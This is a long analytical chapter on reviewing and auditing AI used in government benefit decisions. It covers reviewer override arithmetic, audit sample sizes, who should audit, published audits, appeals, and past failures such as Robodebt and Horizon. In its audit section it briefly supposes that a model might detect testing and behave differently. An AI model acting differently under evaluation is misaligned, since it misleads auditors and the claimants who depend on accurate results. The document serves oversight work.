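The trial shows that officials decided better with the tool than without it. A benefit office that already plans to use AI also needs to know whether AI with reviewers does better than AI alone. Grimon and Mills couldn't run a trial of the tool alone for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated its likely results. They concluded that people using the tool would probably do better than the tool alone, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than the trial.

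The social workers could also draw on what the caller had just reported, which the algorithm didn't have. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better than the AI. An office whose staff get 10% of claims wrong and whose AI gets 6% wrong may therefore make more errors with staff review than with the AI alone. Its reviewers are more likely to help if they can telephone the claimant than if they only reread the file the AI has already processed.

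### When review pays

Suppose the office's reviewers check all 100,000 recommendations. They catch 40% of the 6,000 errors, which removes 2,400. They also wrongly overturn 2.5% of the 94,000 correct recommendations, which adds 2,350. The office then has 5,950 errors, only 50 fewer than without review. At $50 an hour, the reviews cost about $1.7 million, or $33,000 for each error avoided.

The 2.5% applies to far more claims than the 40% does. Wrongly overturning one more percentage point of the correct recommendations adds 940 errors, while catching one more percentage point of the errors removes only 60.

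| Errors caught | Correct recommendations wrongly overturned | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.5% | 7,150 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 5,950 |
| 60% | 2.5% | 4,750 |
| 40% | 1% | 4,540 |
| 40% | 0.5% | 4,070 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 2,870 |

Cutting how often reviewers override correct decisions from 2.5% to 1% would prevent more errors than raising how often they correct wrong ones from 40% to 60%, and it is probably easier. The office could require reviewers to name the document or rule that justifies each override, and have a second person check it. This would mean checking 4,750 overrides, which adds less than 5% to the work. If the second person upheld 90% of the correct overrides and blocked 80% of the wrong ones, 4,310 errors would remain. Each error avoided would then cost about $1,000.

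The office could also show reviewers fewer correct recommendations. If all 6,000 errors are wrongful denials, as in the earlier example, reviewers need only see the 56,000 denials. They would again catch 2,400 errors but wrongly overturn 1,250 denials. That would leave 4,850 errors and take little more than half the work. The new errors would all be wrongful awards, which most people would consider less serious. But the office must know from re-review that the AI's awards are sound, because reviewers would no longer see them.

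### Testing the reviewers

An office can do this arithmetic only if it has measured how its own reviewers perform. The simplest way to find out whether they help is to re-review a random sample of their overrides. For a yes-or-no claim, each correct override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error. In the example, about 202 of every 400 overrides would be correct, so the office would learn that its review barely reduces errors.

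That sample doesn't include the errors that reviewers approved. To count those, the office can insert test cases into the ordinary workload. It would take old files on whose correct outcome independent reviewers have agreed, and attach a wrong recommendation with a realistic fault, such as a garbled scan, a missing page or a rule that doesn't apply. With about 370 such files, the office could estimate the share of errors caught to within five percentage points. Reviewers should know that the office does this but not which files are tests. The wrong recommendations should stay rare, because someone who expects half of a batch to be wrong will read it more suspiciously than usual.

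Time per case is easier to measure and can reveal reviews that were not real checks, such as 45 seconds spent on a 40-page medical file. The office should compare the times for recommended awards and recommended denials, because an average could hide the habit that the ICO found among employers. A long time is weak evidence of a careful review, since the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it, and a minimum time would encourage reviewers to do that.

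The *override rate* is the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers reject. In the worked example it is 4.75%. Rejecting recommendations at random could produce the same rate, but the reviewers would then have caught only 285 errors and created 4,465 new ones, leaving 10,180 errors in total.

A low override rate may mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking it. Regulators worry about the second possibility. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. A high rate may mean that the AI is poor, or that reviewers distrust it or disagree with the law it applies. Green adds that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be fixed or withdrawn. Setting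 a target for overrides would be a mistake, because reviewers who fell short could meet it by overturning correct decisions.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. But agreeing with a correct recommendation isn't bias, so an office should count agreement with wrong recommendations separately.

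Reviewers can also decide the claim before they see the AI's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and it was one of the few remedies he found promising. The office should store the first answer so that a reviewer can't change it to match the AI's without leaving a record.

If staff get 10% of claims wrong, the AI gets 6% wrong, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 14,800 of 100,000 claims and make the same mistake on 600. A third person then decides the disputed claims. Even if that person got a fifth of them wrong, the office would be left with about 3,560 errors, fewer than the 5,950 above. In practice more of their errors will overlap, because staff and the AI read the same incomplete files. The method also saves no labour, since staff decide every claim as they did before. An office might use it only for denials that would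 leave someone without an income, and for a small random share of other claims to check that its reviewers can still decide a case themselves.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Many offices will want the AI to settle the easy claims and send the doubtful ones to people. The software can flag a claim when the model gives a low confidence score or different answers on repeated runs. Suppose it flags 10,000 claims containing 3,600 of the 6,000 errors. Reviewers with the same skill as before would correct 1,440 errors and introduce 160 new ones, leaving 4,720. That is fewer errors than would remain if they reviewed every claim, and it takes a tenth of the work.

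But the other 2,400 errors are in the 90,000 claims that nobody reads. Seck calls these silent errors, meaning wrong decisions that take effect without any signal that a person should check them. He tested a system he designed on 11 appeals over whether a health insurer should approve treatment. It held its mistakes for human review, while two standard ways of prompting a model each produced five or six silent errors.

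Eleven cases are thin evidence, and Seck reports that his system got ten of them right but also describes two that it got wrong. A system can also avoid silent errors by sending every case to a person, so the number of silent errors means little without the number of referrals.

A model's uncertainty also isn't a reliable sign of its mistakes. When the scanner misreads 20 metres as 200, the model receives a clear number and will probably give the same confident answer on every run. In the Colorado unemployment tests, AI systems usually made a decision even when critical facts were missing. The office should therefore flag some claims by rules that don't depend on the model, such as missing pages, handwritten evidence, or a type of illness on which the AI has done badly. It should also run cases with known errors through the system before launch and count how many are flagged.

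After launch, the only way to find the silent errors is to re-review claims that nothing flagged. In this example, a random sample of 1,500 such claims would contain about 40 silent errors. That is enough to show that the total is in the low thousands and to start looking for what the affected claims have in common.

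## Auditing a system before and during use

An office that samples its own unflagged claims may not want to find many errors. In an audit, people who don't run the system examine it against requirements set beforehand. Some audits check whether the office has the right controls and documents, and others look for wrong decisions, so a system can easily pass one kind and fail the other.

### The steps of an audit

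The auditor first specifies which decisions, system version, period and requirements the audit will cover. "Did version 3 wrongly refuse more than 8% of qualifying claimants between January and March?" can be answered by reviewing cases, whereas "Is the AI trustworthy?" is too vague to answer. The audit should also cover the scanner that prepares the files and the officials who review the output, because either can introduce errors.

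Auditors also need to know which systems exist, and public lists have gaps. In June 2025 the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had 126 active uses of AI, according to a GAO review from March 2026. The agency left 65 of them, more than half, out of its public reporting because they were too sensitive or were exempt as research.

Auditors next need access to the system. Experts whom GAO consulted for its 2021 framework wanted agencies to give outside assessors the system's test results, change logs, main design choices, and a copy of the model or its code. An agency that uses a hosted language model has no copy to give, so its contract should let auditors run cases on the exact version in use.

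The auditor also needs a complete list of decisions so that she can draw her own sample. She can check the list against another record. If the office posted 25,000 decision letters in three months but its log contains 24,100 decisions, she should find out why 900 are missing before she draws the sample.

The auditor then checks whether the required documents exist, whether staff wrote them before the launch, and whether they agree with one another. GAO's framework helps because it lists 31 practices, with questions and procedures for auditing each. For example, an agency should define performance measures that others can reproduce, state how much drift it will accept, and record what its monitoring found and what it did in response. Checking the documents is fairly quick, but none of the 31 practices sets a limit on errors, so an agency could follow them all and still run a poor system.

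Next, the auditor tests the system on chosen files with agreed answers, including files with rare illnesses, files with missing pages, and pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name. If the system gets 30 of 100 wrong, she has 30 errors to investigate, but it would be a mistake to report an error rate of 30%, because she picked files that were likely to expose faults.

The auditor estimates the error rate by re-reviewing a random sample of live decisions. A new system hasn't made any, but the office can arrange a shadow run, in which the system processes incoming claims while staff make the real decisions without seeing its output. The system's errors then harm nobody, and because the claims are real and current, a model is less likely to detect that it is being tested.

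A useful finding states the requirement, what the auditor found, the cause and the likely consequence. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General, does this well. The department requires a senior official to authorise the security of every computer system before it operates. Of the department's 82 operational AI uses, 73 had no such authorisation. The inspectors attribute this to the department prioritising AI adoption over security and governance, and they warn of data breaches. A finding about benefit decisions should also estimate how many people were affected.

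Auditors should release urgent findings before the final report. According to FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs released part of an unfinished review because the department's health service was using generative AI in clinical settings without a formal way to track the risks.

The last step is to check that the agency fixed the problem. The Department of Agriculture agreed to all four of its inspectors' recommendations and promised to complete them between June and December 2026. The inspectors accepted these plans and asked for no further response, so the department will send its proof of completion to its own finance office. For one recommendation, the proof is a copy of a new checklist, which won't show whether anyone uses it. But GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed what the agency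 did. Where an audit has found wrong decisions, the best proof is a new random sample of decisions made after the repair.

### How many cases an auditor needs

The size of the sample depends on how common errors are and how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an error rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points, the auditor multiplies the share of wrong decisions by the share of correct ones, multiplies that by 3.84, and divides by the square of the margin:

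0.10 × 0.90 × 3.84 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138 cases

The 3.84 sets the confidence level at 95%. If many auditors each drew 138 cases at random, about 95 in 100 of them would estimate the true rate to within 5 percentage points.

| Error rate | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 87 cases | 542 | 2,167 |
| 10% | 138 | 864 | 3,457 |
| 30% | 323 | 2,017 | 8,067 |

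Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The number of decisions the office makes hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. An office with 10,000 claims a year needs to sample nearly as many cases as one with 100,000, which is hard on small agencies.

At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 138 cases takes 46 hours. Almost any agency can find the time for that, but the resulting estimate is very rough. Suppose the law allows an error rate of 8%, and the auditor finds 8 errors in 138 cases, or 5.8%. The true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 10%, so she has not shown that the system meets the limit. With 60 errors in 1,000 cases, the range would be about 4.5% to 7.5%, and the system would pass. The standard should require the whole range to fall below the limit, because otherwise an agency has a reason to prefer small samples.

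An auditor needs far larger samples to measure severe errors, such as cutting off someone who has no other income, because they are rare. Suppose she re-reviews 3,000 decisions and finds no severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. She can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but she can't claim more than that. In an office with 100,000 claims a year, nearly 100 people could still suffer a severe error. If she had found one severe error, she could only have ruled out rates above about 1 in 630.

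Those 3,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours. The auditor can instead focus on claims where severe errors are possible. If only 4,000 of the claims come from people who would be left with nothing, she can re-review 1,000 of those. Finding no severe errors among them would suggest at most about ten in the whole group. This takes a third of the work and gives a much stronger result, provided she has identified the right group.

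Each group that the audit reports on separately needs its own sample. If 5% of claims rest mainly on mental illness, a random sample of 1,000 claims will contain about 50 of them. With an error rate of 30% in that group, the margin of error would be plus or minus 13 percentage points. An auditor who wants 138 such claims should sample from that group directly, because a random sample of all claims would need to include about 2,760 to yield that many.

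Comparing groups is harder still. If the auditor knows two groups' error rates to within 5 percentage points each, she knows the gap between them only to within about 7. If she compares 20 groups that the system treats equally well, one of them will probably look unusual by chance. She should take a second sample from that group before accusing anyone of discrimination.

After a material model change, the office must start counting reviewed decisions again, because decisions by the old version are weak evidence about the new one. If the office re-reviews 50 decisions a month and its supplier makes a material change every two months, it will never have more than 100 cases for any version. It would do better to review 138 decisions (about a third of one day's claims) straight after each change, and fewer later on. Showing after every change that severe errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 would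 take 6,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. An agency that can't pay for this should accept fewer updates.

### Who should do the audit

Nobody is ideally placed to do all of this. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit inside the agency | Weak, because it answers to the managers who chose the system | Knows the claims and the law, often lacks AI testers | Immediate |
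| Inspector general | Separate from those managers, but the head may be a political appointee | Strong on records and controls | Wide within the department, less so with suppliers |
| National audit office | Strong | Can share AI specialists across agencies, knows less about individual claims | Wide legal powers, but audits are infrequent |
| Hired firm | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Can be the best at technical testing | Whatever the contract allows |

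A unit inside the agency can check a new version the day it arrives, but managers can leave it understaffed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A related council meant to share advice across the military didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

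Inspectors general are more independent of management, though politics can still affect their work. At a House hearing in February 2026, members questioned the independence of the Department of Agriculture's inspectors after the removal of the previous inspector general, Phyllis Fong, and were concerned that her successor had worked in the Secretary's office, according to a summary by the Indigenous Food and Agriculture Initiative (2026). Three months later, the inspectors still published their report criticizing the department's AI, at least on security.

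The independence of the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is more firmly protected than that of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to its annual report, *Geïntegreerd Verslag 2022*, the Court decides what to investigate and how, even when parliament or the government requests an audit, and has special legal powers for its investigations. GAO works for Congress and depends more on what Congress wants. For example, it reviewed AI at the Pentagon at the request of a Senate committee.

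A firm hired by the agency it audits has a conflict of interest because it wants to be hired again. State reviewers of food assistance have a similar conflict because they work for the governments that pay for high error rates. Outside firms can still be useful, since few inspectors could test AI products themselves, and the Department of Agriculture is considering a contract with one to do so. An audit office could choose the firm, draw the sample, publish the result and bill the agency. Experienced claims officials from another region could re-review the sampled claims, since an engineer can't tell whether a back injury meets the legal test.

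### Nine Dutch algorithms

The best-known government audit of this kind is the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The year before, the Court had set basic requirements for governance, data and the model, privacy, and computer security, with ethics considered in all four. It then picked nine algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and it thought were likely to have problems. It left out pilots and systems no longer in use.

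Three of the nine algorithms examined in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) met all the requirements. These three decide whether people are medically fit to drive, match traffic fines to number plates, and check the regularity of benefit payments.

Six failed, and many of the failures were mundane. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The migration service and the identity data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity data office also couldn't check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police didn't check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely.

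*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report in Dutch, describes seven of the nine algorithms as technically simple, such as decision trees that apply the rules for housing benefit. The two complex ones, for photographs and crime, only supported officials. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how language models would perform. The Court also chose the nine for their risk and warns against generalising from them, so the results do not show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fail.

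These findings are about controls, and the Court's summary gives no error rate for any of the nine systems. The Court found that the police weren't checking their system enough for bias. According to a minister's answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Court said it couldn't conclude whether the selection criteria had been discriminatory without looking deeper into the algorithm. The minister asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks, and the police set up a working group. Better records would help the next auditor, but someone still has to test the system.

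The minister later objected that the Court had used the wrong law. The Court had faulted the police for not doing a privacy assessment under general data protection law. The police are subject to a separate law, and they had concluded that it didn't require an assessment for this system (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The auditor and the agency could have settled this disagreement when they set the audit's scope.

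In its comments in an Algemene Rekenkamer document (2022), the identity data office said it had already stopped its supplier from changing the algorithm without the office's knowledge. It added that nobody had complained about the algorithm. This is poor evidence that the software works, because a person whose photograph it wrongly rejects will probably just take another one, and can't know whether it rejects people with their skin colour more often.

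Switching off a criticised system has drawbacks too. When the Dutch social insurance bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The Court's audit doesn't seem to have changed habits across the Dutch government. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Court found the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems. About half had not had a proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms.

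### Missing paperwork and wrong decisions

Three US audits in 2026 found similar gaps. At the Department of Agriculture, inspectors also picked eight AI uses that looked high-impact and asked for evidence that the department had assessed whether they were. The department had not done or documented these reviews as required, so it may not know which of its systems need the strictest safeguards.

Their report also shows how an agency can comply with a rule without achieving much. The department met four of the seven federal requirements the inspectors checked, including appointing a chief AI officer and publishing a strategy, but missed the April 2026 deadline for the high-impact safeguards. The inspectors also found that it complied with the duty to publish an annual list of AI uses, although they couldn't verify that the list was complete or accurate, because the people who run each system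 report on it themselves.

The inspector general who oversees the IRS examined five high-impact AI uses that help choose which cases staff work on. Four had no records of data testing. Staff said they had checked the data, and managers said documenting the checks had not been a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The checks may well have been good, but without records nobody outside the agency can confirm that. This is of some concern because all five systems draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises against using it instead of the source systems for operational decisions, as ExecutiveGov reports. The IRS says it introduced standard data checks in July 2026 and will finish the missing impact assessments by November.

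In a report of October 14, 2026, GAO examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, from target recognition to AI agents. Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four said none of the requirements for their system matched the principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, as GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The principles come from a memo and are not binding rules.

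Officials gave these answers about their own projects, and some are hard to interpret. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their system and four had not, but those four may have safer systems or may not have looked for risks. GAO cautions that ten cases can't show how common any of this is among the department's 378 or more AI uses. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, so the department's agreement evidently doesn't guarantee that it will act.

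| Audit | What the auditors examined | Main finding | Evidence of wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022 | 9 algorithms chosen for risk | 6 failed basic requirements | None measured, but a risk of discrimination |
| USDA Office of Inspector General, May 2026 | All 82 operational AI uses | 73 lacked security authorisation | None |
| Tax inspector general, September 2026 | 5 high-impact uses | 4 lacked data-testing records | None measured |
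| GAO, October 2026 | 10 Pentagon uses | 3 respondents unsure about monitoring | None |

None of these audits measured how often a system was wrong, and most weren't designed to. They don't establish that the systems make bad decisions, or that the three Dutch systems that passed make good ones.

Auditors can find errors by checking a system's outputs. The tax inspector general examined an arrangement under which the immigration enforcement agency asked the IRS for the addresses of more than 1.2 million people and received about 47,000. The automated matching wrongly labelled some incomplete or inaccurate addresses as valid, according to the Associated Press article *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*. The article doesn't describe the matching as AI, but an auditor could check an AI system's outputs in much the same way.

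Poor records can also defeat this kind of audit. The same inspector general checked the performance figures for the tax agency's live chat service and found calculation errors, according to the news site MeriTalk. The IRS had classed only 290,181 of 635,684 chats in 2023 and 2024 as resolved, but the data were too unreliable for the auditors to work out the precise rate. Missing paperwork matters mainly because it stops people from finding out whether the decisions are right.

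### Deference to audit

A good audit might also help courts. Suppose 300 people who lost their benefits sue, each arguing that the AI system is unreliable. Without an audit, judges who know little about software would have to hear rival experts in case after case.

Caputo proposes that courts practise "deference to audit". A court would check whether an agency had audited its AI system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. If it had, the court would give weight to the agency's use of the system. US courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, on the theory that the agency had the expertise. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and Caputo doesn't want to bring it back.

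The proposal has two attractions. The court would examine one audit instead of 300 sets of expert evidence. The proposal would also reward agencies for looking for errors, whereas at present an agency that audits its system carefully may only be producing evidence for the people who sue it.

The main danger is that the audit becomes a formality. Caputo himself complains that administrative law has replaced review of substance with "procedural proxies", and a certificate that an audit took place could become another such proxy, much like the accuracy rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Deference would make this more serious, because passing the audit would protect the agency from lawsuits.

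An agency could get a passing audit for a system that should fail without cheating. Suppose a system gets 12% of claims wrong, and an audit passes any system with an error rate of 8% or less in a sample of 50 claims. The system has about a 27% chance of passing by luck. If the agency may hire three firms and show the court only the best result, the chance rises to 61%. With a sample of 1,000, the system would almost never pass. Agencies should therefore have to register each audit before it starts and publish every result.

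Courts would also need other conditions before deferring. Someone other than the agency should choose the auditor, and the auditor should draw the sample. The definition of error should be public before the audit, and results should be reported separately for the groups most at risk. A second body should repeat some of the reviews, as federal reviewers do with food assistance. It could also test the auditor with planted errors, as an office can test its own reviewers. Deference should end when the agency materially changes the model or fails to correct what the audit found.

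None of the four audits in the table above would qualify, because the auditors were answering other questions and did not measure an error rate. This suggests that courts would have few suitable audits to defer to for some time.

Even an excellent audit can support only limited deference. It can rebut a claim that the system is generally unreliable, if the person suing has no evidence to the contrary. It can't settle what the law means, which is for the court to decide, or show that a particular decision was right. A system that passes still gets some claims wrong, and the claim from the woman whose walking limit became 200 metres may be one of them. A court that rejected her case because of the audit would be using the system's average accuracy to answer a question about her medical evidence.

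## Appeals, and correcting errors in bulk

The woman whose walking limit was wrongly recorded as 200 metres can appeal against her refusal, but she first has to learn which number the office used. Her doctor's letter gives the correct limit, so she could not find the error from her own papers.

### What someone needs in order to contest a decision

The notice has to give reasons specific to her case. If it mentioned the 200 metres, she could spot the mistake in a minute. If it said only that her medical evidence was insufficient, she would probably ask her doctor for another letter, which the scanner might misread again.

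She also needs the data the office relied on, including the scanned text. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that lawyers contesting automated fraud accusations found that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for them. If the agency had had to send its evidence with each accusation, the lack of it would have been obvious from the start.

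The notice should state that AI helped make the decision and describe what the AI did. The claimant's adviser would then know to ask for the model's version and inputs, and to compare the refusal with those of other clients, even though the notice wouldn't show the claimant what went wrong. A standard line on every letter that the office "may use automated tools" would be of little use.

Whoever hears the challenge must look at the original documents, not just the scanned text, and have the power to grant the benefit.

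People also need something to live on while they wait. When US Social Security stops disability benefits on medical grounds, many people can keep receiving them during the early stages of an appeal if they ask quickly. They may have to repay the money if they lose. Suppose the benefit office cuts off 100 people who each receive $1,250 a month, and their appeals take eight months. Paying them all during the appeals costs $1 million. If 60 win, the office owed them $600,000 of that anyway, so it is risking $400,000, some of which it can recover.

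Paying people while they appeal is harder to justify for new applicants, because it would give people with hopeless claims a reason to appeal. The office can at least hear the most urgent cases first. If it claims that someone owes it money, it can wait for the appeal before collecting. Michigan instead seized paychecks and tax refunds, which led to a lawsuit in 2015, according to the state's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

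### Why appeals miss a fault that affects thousands

Suppose the benefit office decides 400 claims a day, and a faulty update makes a further 3% of its decisions wrong, or 12 a day. If 7% of people appeal, as with initial decisions on the UK's Personal Independence Payment, the office normally receives 28 appeals a day, and the fault adds less than one. Even if people wrongly refused were three times as likely to appeal, the increase would be two or three a day, which managers could easily mistake for normal variation.

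Those appeals are decided too late to prevent many more mistakes. If a typical appeal took 37 weeks to reach a hearing, the UK average for social security, the office would make more than 2,000 further mistakes before a tribunal heard an appeal from the first day.

The tribunal would then correct only one decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* points out that judges mostly handle cases one at a time, and gives the example of *Herring v. United States* (2009). Nobody had updated a database, so police arrested a man on a warrant that had not been in force for months. The Supreme Court let his conviction stand, partly because the majority didn't consider the mistake systematic. But one man's case file can't show how many other warrants in the database were out of date.

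A single case can occasionally expose a fault that affects many others. New York City's medical examiner's office used a secret program to interpret mixtures of DNA. When a defendant objected, a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code. Outside experts found serious flaws in it, and the office stopped using the program. Few benefit claimants, however, could pay for experts to do this.

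The office would learn more from appeals if it sorted them by model version, type of claim and alleged mistake. Eighteen extra appeals in a month would go unnoticed among nearly 600, but they would stand out if all 18 alleged that the office had ignored the second page of a medical report.

### Four failures

Most of the best-known failures of this kind didn't involve AI. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, applied fixed rules, and the UK Post Office's Horizon was accounting software. Only the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal involved a model that learned from data. That model was used to select people for checks, and officials made the demands for money.

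Robodebt looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. It took each person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even when he had no work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that this method was neither accurate nor lawful as the government used it. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) counts 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people. Other counts put the number of people nearer 400,000.

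The government had early warnings. As minister for government services, Shorten told parliament that initial legal advice had gone against the scheme before its launch in 2015 (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly questioned the averaging. The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning but didn't appeal to its second tier, which would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

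Another check, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, failed the same year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a deputy secretary had misled the investigation, according to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

The department ended Robodebt in November 2019, while Victoria Legal Aid was pursuing the test case that established the scheme was unlawful. A 2020 settlement returned A$751 million and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

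MiDAS made much the same mistake with quarterly wages. If someone earned $7,800 in six weeks and then lost her job, the system spread those wages over the 13-week quarter, at $600 a week, so she seemed to have worked while claiming benefits. It treated such discrepancies as fraud and added penalties. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions.

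The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a re-review of 22,427 cases, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The computer appears to have decided these cases alone. Where staff had played some part, the agency overturned 47.5% of the first 14,454 cases it re-reviewed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the lower rate doesn't prove that staff prevented errors. Together, the reviews overturned about three-quarters of the cases.

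The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It later announced $20.8 million in refunds, but many people had already lost homes or gone bankrupt. A court did not give final approval to a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024.

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used a learned model to score applications for risk, and not being a Dutch citizen could raise the score. Officials then investigated, and often demanded the whole allowance back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. They based these demands on a reading of the law that the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. A model that ignored nationality would have selected different families, but officials would have demanded just as much money back from them.

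In August 2017, the Dutch ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families. An internal legal adviser had warned that year that the authority was in the wrong, but her memo didn't become public until 2020. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000. Many were still waiting for full compensation in 2025.

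Horizon's bugs made money appear to be missing from post office branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, complained from about 2000, but the Post Office held them liable for the shortfalls. The BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction. It also quotes the public inquiry's finding that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as it used the original Horizon system. The wrongful convictions continued until 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

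By September 30, 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, and 87% of claims had been settled, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Spread yearly income evenly | Spread quarterly wages evenly and presumed fraud | Targeted families unfairly and demanded whole allowances back | Showed false shortfalls |
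| Number affected | About 400,000 to 526,000 people | About 40,000 people accused, most of them wrongly | More than 40,000 parents | About 1,000 prosecuted, over 14,000 compensated |
| First clear warning | Legal advice before the 2015 launch | Lawsuits and press reports by mid-2015 | Ombudsman's report and internal memo in 2017 | Complaints from about 2000 |
| From warning to stopping | Over 4 years | A few months, after nearly 2 years of use | About 2 years | About 15 years |
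| From stopping to repayment | 1 year for the main refunds, nearly 6 for the second settlement | About 2 years for refunds, over 8 for damages | Unfinished after more than 5 years | Unfinished after about 11 years |

The dates of the first warnings are debatable, because people usually complain before anyone records a pattern. But for any reasonable choice of dates, denial accounts for most of the delay in stopping Robodebt and Horizon, and for much of the delay in the Netherlands. Stopping these practices required hardly any engineering. Australia announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and Michigan gave fraud decisions back to trained staff.

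Technology was still part of the problem. It let Australia raise debts quickly, and a subpostmaster could hardly prove that a bug had caused a shortfall when the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the system. In Michigan, repayment was delayed partly because reviewers needed weekly wage records, which employers were often slow to provide.

### The cost of finding a fault late

If the benefit office discovers its faulty update after ten working days, it will have made 120 wrong decisions, compared with 3,000 if the discovery takes a year (250 working days).

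The money owed grows faster than the number of people affected. Suppose all the extra errors are wrongful refusals of a benefit worth $15,000 a year. After ten working days, the 120 people have gone without it for an average of one week, and after a year, the 3,000 have gone without it for an average of six months.

| | Found after 10 working days | Found after 250 working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
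| Wrong decisions caused by the fault | 120 | 3,000 |
| Decisions the office must search | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Money already owed | About $35,000 | About $22.5 million |

Waiting 25 times as long multiplies the debt by about 650, because there are more victims and each has waited longer. The table also understates the difference in harm. A family can usually survive a week without the benefit, but may lose its home after six months.

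The office is unlikely to find the fault in ten days by re-reviewing live decisions. It would need to re-review about 550 cases to have a good chance of telling a 9% error rate from the usual 6%. If it re-reviews 1,000 a year, that would take more than half a year, and the fault would cause about 1,650 wrong decisions in that time. To re-review 550 cases in ten days, the office would need two or three full-time staff.

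Rerunning the system on 2,000 solved cases is much quicker. If the set resembles the live claims, the update will wrongly change about 60 outcomes, three times the 20 that differ through random variation. The office could discover this before the update reached any claimant. But the test would miss a fault affecting a kind of claim the set didn't include, so re-review and complaints still matter.

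### What the office should have to do

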